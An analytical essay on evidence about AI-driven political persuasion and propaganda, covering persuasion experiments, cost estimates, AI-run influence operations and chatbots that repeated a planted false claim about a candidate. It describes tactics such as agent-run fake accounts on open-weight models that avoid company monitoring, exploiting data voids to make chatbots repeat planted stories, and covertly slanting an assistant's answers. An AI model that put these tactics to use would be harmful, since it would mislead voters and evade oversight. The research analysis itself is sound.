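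Propagandists often want people to act, and a changed survey answer may not lead to action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign eight real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A chat of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

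The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at winning signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the techniques won the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points. A modest correlation would be hard to detect, though, because even the worst strategy won many signatures and the eight differed by only 7.5 points.

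Opinions changed most among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. A propagandist who wants signatures, donations or a crowd may therefore only need to find sympathisers and prompt them to act, without changing anyone's mind. Personal data could be more useful for finding those people than for deciding what to say to them.

The fourth debater experiment compared the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, with canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much. (The first version of the paper put the ratio at just under three.) When the researchers gave the same people a new £1 about four and a half months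 later, they could detect no effect from either. That may not matter to a charity or a campaign, which would already have the money or the signature.

### What paid volunteers can show

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from survey websites. They had agreed to give a researcher their attention, and many had nothing else to distract them. This affects some findings more than others.

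The comparisons are probably sound. The AI and the debaters argued with the same kind of people under the same conditions, so paying the listeners probably didn't give the AI its lead. Research on survey experiments has found that treatments that work better than others on paid volunteers also tend to do so on representative samples. When Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their 2025 results to match the British population by age, sex and education, the results barely changed.

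Participants also probably weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since some of the effect was still there months later and people gave their names and email addresses to campaign groups. People in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven.

The size of the effects is much less certain outside the laboratory because, as Kalla pointed out, a chatbot can't make anyone sit through its argument. The 13-point figure comes from people who did, typically for 14 minutes. People who would never sign up for a study may be harder to persuade. The participants also heard only one side, whereas in a real election the other party would have a chatbot too, and some of the effects would cancel out. The human persuaders were strangers who typed, so the results don't show that AI would beat a friend, a local priest or a good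 speaker in front of a crowd.

Hidden campaigns might be more or less persuasive than the experiments suggest. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their opinions still shifted. Earlier research, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive. But people do seem to be harder to persuade when they suspect the model of political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested this with a chatbot that tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics. A campaign that conceals its sponsor avoids that suspicion until somebody exposes it.

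Political campaigns have reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, which makes a better test possible. A campaign could randomly choose which voters its AI will text, then compare everyone it texted, including those who never replied, with everyone it didn't. Turnout records would show whether the texts got people to vote, and a survey months later would show whether they had changed any opinions.

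## What it costs to change a mind when attention must be won

Most of those experiments paid people to listen, but a campaign has to find its own listeners, and most of the people it approaches will ignore it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, including the cost of finding listeners, a chatbot persuades a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a video advert. But this result depends on an assumption about how badly adverts work outside the laboratory, and under a milder assumption adverts are cheaper.

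### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues took their framework from the political scientist John Zaller. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller argued that a message changes someone's mind only if they receive it, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. The chance of this is the chance that they receive the message multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have. Receiving takes slightly more than exposure, because someone looking at their phone during an advert may hear it without taking anything in.

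The people who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to persuade. The teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people who think a lot about an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People also resist arguments that clash with their politics, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. (RAS stands for "receive, accept, sample"; "sample" refers to how people form answers to survey questions.) Suppose a keen follower of politics receives 80 per cent of a campaign's messages and accepts 5 per cent of those, while someone with a mild interest receives 40 per cent and accepts 20 per cent of those. The campaign persuades the keen follower with 4 per cent of its messages and the other person with 8 per cent. Someone who ignores politics might accept 40 per cent of the messages they receive but receive only 5 per cent, so just 2 per cent of the campaign's messages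 would persuade them.

Zaller later thought his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* had overstated how far political leaders shape opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, he still called the core of the model sound but said the book had understated the force of opinions that leaders can't easily change.

When an experiment pays people to chat, nearly all of them receive the message, so the experiment mostly measures whether they accept it. The model also suggests that persuasion is harder for a campaign that has to rely on people choosing to chat. An advert that viewers can't skip reaches some people who never think about immigration, but a chatbot that invites people to discuss it will mostly attract those who already care about it, and they are probably better at resisting persuasion.

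### How the estimate works

In the main experiment, 5,198 people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants, and were about equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues estimated that each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points five weeks later. A second experiment, with a newer model and real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds, also found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

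Chen and colleagues then bought conversations in three ways. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39, including the participant's payment, the site's fees and the AI. They also spent $199.74 on Facebook-style adverts, through the company Meta, that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Those adverts produced 55 conversations at $3.63 each, and the AI added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. In a second round of Meta adverts, they offered a $1 gift card to anyone who chatted, and each conversation cost $2.64. Dividing each figure by the 5-point effect gives the cost per persuaded voter:

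- Prolific: $2.39 ÷ 0.05 = $48
- Meta adverts with a gift card: $2.64 ÷ 0.05 = $53
- Meta adverts alone: $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74

For the video, campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that a thousand views of an unskippable YouTube advert had cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that the advert would keep only 1 per cent of its laboratory effect, or 0.05 percentage points, in a real campaign. Changing one mind would then cost $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

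Almost all of the $3.68 went on getting somebody to talk. The AI accounted for about 5 cents, a little over 1 per cent, so if it had been free, the $74 would have fallen to $73.

A "persuaded voter" in these sums is someone who changes their answer to a policy question and hasn't changed it back five weeks later. The paper sometimes calls this a vote, but the experiments didn't measure votes. The 5-point figure is close to the average for the survey's three immigration questions but a little low for the tuition question, where the paper's appendix gives about 7 points after five weeks. Using 7 would cut every cost here by more than a quarter without changing how the chatbot compares with the advert.

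### Cutting the advert's effect but not the chatbot's

The 1 per cent came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals. Chen and colleagues told them that a video had moved opinion by 16 points in an experiment, and asked how much of that effect would remain a day after someone saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advert. Answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. Chen and colleagues used the lowest because field studies often find very small effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. They left the chatbot's effect at its full laboratory size, which they acknowledge may overstate it.

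The table applies the same cuts to both. Only the $100 and the three chatbot figures in the "all of it" column come directly from the paper. The rest were recalculated from its numbers, and the largest are rounded.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Keeps all of its laboratory effect | Keeps 14% | Keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $340 | $4,800 |
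| Chatbot, Meta advert and gift card | $2.64 | $53 | $380 | $5,300 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert alone | $3.68 | $74 | $530 | $7,400 |

If the advert and the chatbot lose the same share of their laboratory effect, the advert is 48 to 74 times cheaper per mind changed, whatever that share is, because it was about as persuasive in the laboratory and a view costs far less than a conversation. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, its cheapest version beats the advert on cost only when the advert keeps less than about 2 per cent of its own effect.

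There is good reason to cut the chatbot's effect by less, because someone who types replies must be paying some attention, whereas an advert can play with no one watching. Still, the chatbot is unlikely to keep all of its effect. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. If the chatbot kept half its effect, it would cost about $95 to $150 per persuaded voter, still far more than the advert's $7.

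The price of the advert may also be too high. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, at which an advert that kept 14 per cent of its effect would persuade a voter for about 40 cents to $1.20. The experts also estimated the effect after one day, so their answers allowed for some fading. Chen and colleagues applied the discount to an effect that had already faded for five weeks.

The best argument for the 1 per cent comes from field experiments on real campaigns. In 2018 Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the paper, and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in "The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections". Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If that is right, an advert for a well-known candidate might cost far more than $100 for each vote it changes,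 or change none.

However, many of those experiments tested conversations, on doorsteps and by telephone. If volunteers who talk to voters in person rarely change their choice of candidate, the estimate of a chatbot's effect on that choice should be cut sharply too. But the zero is for candidates, while Chen and colleagues tested policies, on which many voters have weaker opinions. For a policy, 14 per cent seems a more reasonable guess than 1 per cent, though it is only the median answer from a dozen people.

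### What better models change

In the later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer chatbots beat the video on the tuition policy by 20.3 points to 13.5, or about 1.5 to 1. If the chatbot's lasting effect grew in the same proportion, it would cost $32 to $49 per persuaded voter with no cut and about $230 to $350 with the 14 per cent cut. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' lead was about 2.3 to 1, which would lower the range with the cut to roughly $150 to $230, still well above the advert's $7.

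Even these savings may be overstated. In the second experiment of 2025, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, while the video raised it by 19.1. The chatbots therefore seem to have overtaken the video mainly because the video did worse in the later study. The two studies recruited different people at different times, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that better models have made each conversation much more effective.

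The newer chatbots also took up more of people's time, typically writing 614 words in the first of the two later experiments, compared with 281 in the 2025 test of Claude 3.7. In the experiments with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so the listener's time alone cost about £2.80. If a model persuades people by telling them more, they have to stay longer, and the campaign has to pay for that attention somehow.

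### How few people want to talk

A well-funded campaign could still run out of people willing to chat. The Meta advert with the gift card reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or about 1 in 113, said at least two things to the chatbot. The advert without a reward reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks and 55 conversations. Even among people who started a paid chat, 59 per cent said nothing. The $2.64 figure counts a single statement as a conversation. Requiring two raises the cost per conversation to $3.67 and the cost per persuaded voter to $73.

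Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the gift-card advert to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 minds. They thought this might be too high, because a university had placed the adverts and university surveys tend to get higher response rates. Cutting the estimate to 14 per cent of its original value would leave about 8,000. A campaign that talked to all of Prolific's around 110,000 active users in the United States would gain 5,500 supporters, spread across the whole country.

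For YouTube, the paper gives a reach of 42 million people in a month. At that reach, the advert would change 21,000 minds if it kept 1 per cent of its effect and about 290,000 if it kept 14 per cent.

Campaigns have since found another way to start conversations, by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections that use AI to text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), one firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 for every 100 texts, which is very close to the rate for the gift-card advert. Assuming a text costs 3 cents, each conversation costs about $3, and a 5-point effect would mean a cost of $60 per persuaded voter. The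 firm sells the service, so its figures may be inflated. A voter in Cleveland told NPR she was "super, super annoyed" at getting up to five political texts a day.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on how much a message persuades each person and too little on how many people it reaches. The figures here support that, because better models might double the effect of a conversation, but the number of people who see a message can vary by a factor of thousands.

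### Assistants that already have an audience

All of these calculations assume that the persuader has to buy attention, but the company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 21 per cent said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Only 10 per cent had used or planned to use it to decide how to vote. Labow describes the 21 per cent as "few", but they represent about 55 million people, far more than any campaign could get to talk to its own chatbot.

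An outsider using Meta adverts spent $3.68 per voter reached and persuaded one in 20, so each persuaded voter cost $73.60. A company that slanted its own assistant wouldn't need the adverts. At the same rate of persuasion, it would spend 5 cents per voter, or $1 per persuaded voter, and it would have spent that money on answering the voters' questions anyway.

A quiet slant would probably persuade less than an open argument. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion moved opinion by only about 1 point. A slanted assistant that had the same effect on 55 million people would change 550,000 minds, nearly ten times what Chen and colleagues projected for adverts shown to half the country. A 1-point effect is probably too high an estimate for people who ask one question about their ballot and leave, but it could be too low for people who ask the assistant to choose for them, since Kalla's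 chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots do recommend candidates.

People who ask for a recommendation can be easy to steer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book. If they had chosen at random, 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored book. The actual share ranged from 22 to 61 per cent, depending on how the system promoted them. Most people care more about which party governs them than about which book they read next, so the effect on votes should be much smaller. But a voter who has never heard of the candidates for county judge may be more like someone choosing a book.

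Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, because they decide which positions their models argue for. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that malicious actors could gain control of a widely used assistant. A government with enough power over a company could give it orders, and outsiders can try to plant false stories for chatbots to repeat.

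Anyone can ask an assistant about an election and publish the answer, so a slant strong enough to move many votes would be hard to hide for long, and a company that got caught could lose customers. A slant that appeared only in the last week, or only for voters in a few districts, would be harder to catch. Rival assistants might also lean in different directions. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extends the two-step model to people who hear two opposing streams of messages, which can offset each other. Opposite slants might cancel out across the country in the same way, but someone who uses only one assistant would still hear only one side.

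So the cost of persuasion has fallen very unevenly. Holmes's unknown man still has to pay several dollars for each conversation, while the owner of a popular assistant pays almost nothing. Government control over what people hear has long been a concern of free speech law, and a slanted assistant would give similar power to its private owner, or to whoever can pressure that owner.

### A trial that would settle the matter

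Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of AI persuasion in a real election campaign. Such a trial could measure effects on turnout by comparing everyone the campaign texted with everyone it didn't, but that comparison would be impractical for opinions. If 1 in 100 of the voters texted has a conversation, and it moves their opinion by 5 points, the average effect across everyone texted is 0.05 points. By a standard rule of thumb, a survey would need about 16 million people in each group to detect that reliably.

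A better design is to wait until a voter replies, then have the software randomly assign them a persuasive conversation or one about something unrelated. A separate survey five weeks later asks both groups for their views. Because everyone compared has already chosen to talk, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. Detecting the 0.7 points left after the cut to 14 per cent would take about 82,000 in each. One firm already has 20,000 to 30,000 conversations a year, enough to detect the larger effect even if most people ignored the survey.

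The same trial should also test adverts, with YouTube randomly showing some viewers the campaign's video and others an unrelated one, and it should count every dollar spent on both methods. If the video had a clear effect of 0.7 points, that would show that adverts are a much cheaper way to persuade people. If the trial found no effect, the 1 per cent assumption could still be right, because no affordable survey could detect an effect that small.

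A slanted assistant is harder to test ethically, since the slant might change the result of an election. Researchers could recruit people who agree to take part in a study of political persuasion, and randomly assign half of them to answers slanted towards one candidate and half to answers slanted towards the other. The two slants should roughly cancel out in the election, and the difference in how the two groups voted would show how many votes the owner of an assistant could move.

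## What AI has done for real propaganda campaigns

No propagandist would agree to a trial like that, so the nearest substitute is a campaign that adopted AI partway through and left a record of what it published before and after. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses such a record from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation.

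### One site before and after AI

DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. Most of the site's other articles were there to make it look like a real newspaper. At first the operators stole them word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

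On 20 September 2023 the operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes to them. In one note, the model wrote that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". In others it scored stories for importance, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose what to run.

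The researchers compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before. (It had slowed down in the two months just before the change, and counting those would have exaggerated the increase.)

The range of topics also grew, though it is less clear by how much. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers call "almost twice" but is an increase of about 55 per cent. The measure is an average of how many topics each article mixes, so a site would score zero if each article kept to one topic, even if every article's topic was different. In a separate test, the researchers found much more coverage of guns and crime and less of American domestic news. The Hamas attack on Israel in October explains some of that, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after they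 allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

To test persuasiveness, they showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the change and ten it published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

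These results show little sign of a saving on wages, because the site had already been getting its articles for free. Copying is also about as quick as AI rewriting, so output probably rose because the site had more stories to draw on. A few fiercely partisan sites publish only so many articles, but with a model the site could take a plain story from almost anywhere and add the slant. The new wording also hid the theft from anyone who searched for a copied sentence. But Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the operation's budget. They also didn't measure how many people read the site.

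Other campaigns have increased their output in the same way, often with worse results. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed well-documented campaigns for Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks. They concluded that AI had helped the campaigns produce more content faster, but that its quality had stayed low and few real users engaged with it. One Russia-linked operation, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. A network probably run from China republished Chinese state television's articles under other names but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures.

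### When agents run the accounts

The New York Times investigation of September 2026 covered campaigns that automated much more than the writing. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told the Times that these were among the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating what the accounts said. The groups used open-weight models, so no AI company could monitor what they did.

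Former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group founded one of the firms, IntelEye, in Tel Aviv. The investigation found that IntelEye ran about 1,000 AI-controlled accounts to manipulate discussion before the Israeli elections, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a real influence campaign, since the Internet Research Agency posted on both sides of American arguments.

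Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents' comments had not increased engagement much. If those figures are right, the company paid for about ten accounts to get each one that worked, a distribution cost that generating text for free does not reduce.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described the same shift in an August report that The Jerusalem Post quotes. Meta said people were building AI into automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with little human help, and called this a "technically significant development". A campaign with all these capabilities could still lack an audience.

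Later that month X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy, including data centres and electricity prices. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026), who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, warns that the larger number shows effort rather than impact. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333, or 84 per cent, had received no likes.

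Those networks were taken down a month before ChatGPT's release, so people were already ignoring most fake accounts when humans had to write the posts. If a campaign used AI to post ten times as many tweets of that kind, most of the extra tweets would get no likes either. However, one of the 2022 tweets drew 31,303 likes, replies and other responses, and posting more gives a campaign more chances of a hit like that.

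### Stories that real outlets published

OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a 1 means a campaign stayed within one community or platform, and a 6 means it led to violence, a policy change or some other concrete action. A campaign reaches 4 when mainstream media pick up its material and 5 when prominent people do.

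| Campaign | Main way of reaching people | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five campaigns, May 2024 | Mostly social media posts and comments | 2 or lower |
| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy, June 2026 | Social media comments and images | 1 and 2 |
| Iranian comments, October 2026 | Social media comments | 2 |
| Iranian articles, October 2026 | Articles in small and medium-sized outlets | 4 |
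| Russian campaign in Latin America, October 2026 | Hoaxes and forgeries that the press picked up | 5 |

The two highest ratings come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In the Iranian campaign, the operators invented seven journalists and pitched editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies. Since the same people used the same tool for both, the articles probably reached more people because the outlets already had readers.

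The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" through an invented woman called Mia Clark. It hired people in Latin America to study Indian communities there, and they seem to have worked in good faith, without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports to a superior, but also for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

In one report, the operators said they had carried out a hoax in Peru by posing as Lima's education authority and emailing schools to tell them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles associate Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist, with wartime massacres. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member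 of the European Parliament. The operators' account may be exaggerated, since people reporting their own success to a boss have reason to inflate it. OpenAI cautions that they also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The rise from 2 to 5 in two years doesn't show that AI has made propaganda that much more effective. The hoax needed one short email and some knowledge of what angers Poles. OpenAI says both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. AI may have helped the Iranians more. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. To place a story there, a writer has to satisfy an editor. Darren Linvill of Clemson University,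 who worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English that read as authentic.

### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren have also measured how far a Russian campaign could shift a public conversation. They studied Storm-1516, the operation that spread the yacht story. Its operators invent a story, place it online, and use social media influencers to introduce it to people likely to believe it. If it catches on, real users repeat it without knowing its source. The researchers call this narrative laundering.

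The researchers told Jackson and Hendrix that they had followed 11 stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance over a year and a half. Each story contained a word that almost nobody had previously used in connection with him. For example, a story that his wife had spent a million dollars on jewellery in New York contained the word "Cartier". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the unusual word. That share was close to zero before a story came out and averaged about 8 per cent in the week afterwards.

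This is the strongest evidence that a recent covert campaign got real attention. The method is clever because it needs only post counts, which are easier to get from X than the posts themselves. But the counts include posts from the campaign's own accounts, and they don't distinguish people who mocked the Cartier story from people who believed it. Linvill describes the 11 stories as very well documented, so the average may leave out stories that failed before anyone wrote about them.

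The figure also doesn't show whether the stories displaced other posts. If people usually write 92,000 posts a week about Zelenskyy and an invented story adds 8,000 more, the story makes up 8 per cent of the total without displacing anything. If the total stays at 92,000 and the story still makes up 8 per cent, it has displaced about 7,400 posts about something else, such as the war. Only the second case is the flooding that worries Wu, though even in the first, a reader with limited time may see less about the war.

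Changing what people talk about can help a propagandist even if nobody's beliefs change. Someone who spends an evening arguing that the yacht story is false is still talking about Zelenskyy's honesty, which is a better subject for Russia than the shelling of Ukrainian cities. Linvill also points out that politicians may mistake what they see online for public opinion. A senator who sees thousands of posts about yachts might conclude that voters are tired of paying for Ukraine and vote against aid, even if no voter has changed their mind.

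Most of the persuasion experiments would miss all of this, because they measure whether people agree with a claim. But the last step, in which talk influences a politician's decision, would matter most, and an 8 per cent share of posts doesn't establish that it happened.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to this success. DC Weekly, which carried some of the stories, used AI to write its filler. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, lists AI personas among Storm-1516's methods, along with forged documents, bogus news sites, bot accounts and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that described actors posing as whistle-blowers. Lawfare contributors attribute one video to the group and credit its effect to a short, simple message and a careful lack of clues,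 with masked men, uniforms without unit badges and no landmarks, all of which a film crew could do without AI.

AI probably lets Storm-1516 make more fakes and spend less on actors, but human influencers supply the audience. To separate AI's effect from the influencers', researchers would need to compare stories that used AI with similar ones that didn't, all promoted by the same influencers.

Storm-1516 has since turned to other countries. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites NewsGuard's count of 34 false claims about France and Germany since January 2025, with 274 million views. That is about 8 million views per claim, though one person can account for many views, and a view can last a second.

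### The 2026 midterms and the chatbots

Storm-1516 also targeted the American midterm elections of November 2026. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports fakes about three Senate Democrats. The best-documented one, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, concerned James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people watched it in the first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, which had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

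Many people watched the video, but we can't tell from that how many votes it changed. If one viewer in ten could vote in Texas, and one in a hundred of those switched, the video changed 850 votes. Both fractions are guesses, and the true figure could be several times higher or close to zero.

The next morning, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of such misconduct. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Both companies had announced in September that they had safeguards for the midterms.

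The chatbots got it wrong because of what researchers call a data void, a subject on which no reliable source has yet published anything. A chatbot that searches the web finds only pages by the people who made the story up and those who repeated it. Search engines have had this problem for years, but they show a list of pages, so the reader can see that all of them are obscure, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer in a confident style. The propagandist gets free exposure to someone who has asked about the subject and is paying attention, which Chen and colleagues found expensive to buy.

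It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots, but anyone could exploit the same weakness. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers (128 each). Because GDI chose subjects where it expected the models to do badly, the rate for ordinary political questions must be much lower. GDI proposes a list of sites for chatbots to ignore, which would give whoever keeps the list a good deal of power.

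Data voids tend to close as journalists report on a claim. The danger is greatest in the last days before a vote, when a false story can mislead voters before anyone has checked it. Brandeis relied on counterspeech only where there was time for it, and in those last days there may not be time for it to appear where voters look for an answer.

### Production, persuasion and power

The title of DiResta's article on influence operations, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, offers a useful way to sort these cases. Production is how much material a campaign can make and how good that material is. AI has clearly helped with this, as DC Weekly's output shows. Persuasion is whether the material changes minds, and the evidence from real campaigns is thin. The DC Weekly experiment found that using AI left persuasiveness about the same, and the Zelenskyy study measured how much people talked rather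 than whether they were persuaded.

Power is harder to define, but it includes what a state can do with these tools whether or not it convinces anybody. DiResta first describes propagandists working for the Iranian state, who used Claude to help write their campaigns' guiding principles and organise the Supreme Leader's funeral. Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that Anthropic also stopped attempts to use its models to spy on ethnic minorities and government critics. The Russians in Latin America likewise used ChatGPT mainly for office work.

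A government that already controls television can benefit more from organising its propaganda ministry better and finding its critics sooner than from making each message more persuasive. Once it finds critics, it can imprison them instead of answering them. Much of the worry about AI and free speech is that strangers might fool voters. These cases fit better with Schauer's older worry about what governments do to people who disagree with them.

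### The campaigns that nobody catches

The evidence in this section comes from exposed campaigns, which may be clumsier than the ones that stay hidden. Suppose 100 campaigns are running, 80 clumsy and 20 skilled, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones. They would expose 40 clumsy campaigns and 2 skilled ones, so someone relying on their reports would think about 95 per cent of campaigns are clumsy, when the true figure is 80 per cent. If skilled campaigns also reach more people, the reports would understate what propaganda achieves.

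AI companies are especially likely to miss skilled operators, who can avoid monitoring by running open-weight models, as the groups in the New York Times investigation did. The published record also lags behind the technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full September report behind the Bangladeshi and French cases, covers December 2025 to August 2026, and none of the influence campaigns it describes used the company's strongest models.

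The published cases are also biased in the other direction. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so readers see the more impressive of the campaigns that were clumsy enough to be caught. Exposed campaigns don't always fail, either. Researchers have written about Storm-1516 for years, and it still reached 850,000 people in a day.

The companies also judge for themselves how much effect the campaigns had. OpenAI uses a scale that Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company, where he now investigates campaigns. Finding many operations with little effect makes OpenAI look both vigilant and harmless, so it has reason to prefer that verdict, which it usually reaches. That doesn't make the verdict wrong, and outsiders such as Graphika have reached a similar one. OpenAI's rating of 5 for the Russian campaign is also some evidence of candour.

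The choice of cases may be a bigger problem than the grades. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed probably Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which has been raising money to build data centres, is not neutral on this, but also noted that the company didn't claim foreign propaganda was behind Americans' opposition to the centres.

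Two months earlier, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an American news site that ran AI-generated articles attacking critics of the AI industry. Michael Chen, a "reporter" there who was apparently a bot, had emailed an advocacy group for comment. Model Republic found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm at the centre of OpenAI's $125 million political operation. If that is right, an AI company's allies may run the sort of campaign that the company would include in its threat reports if a foreign government were behind it.

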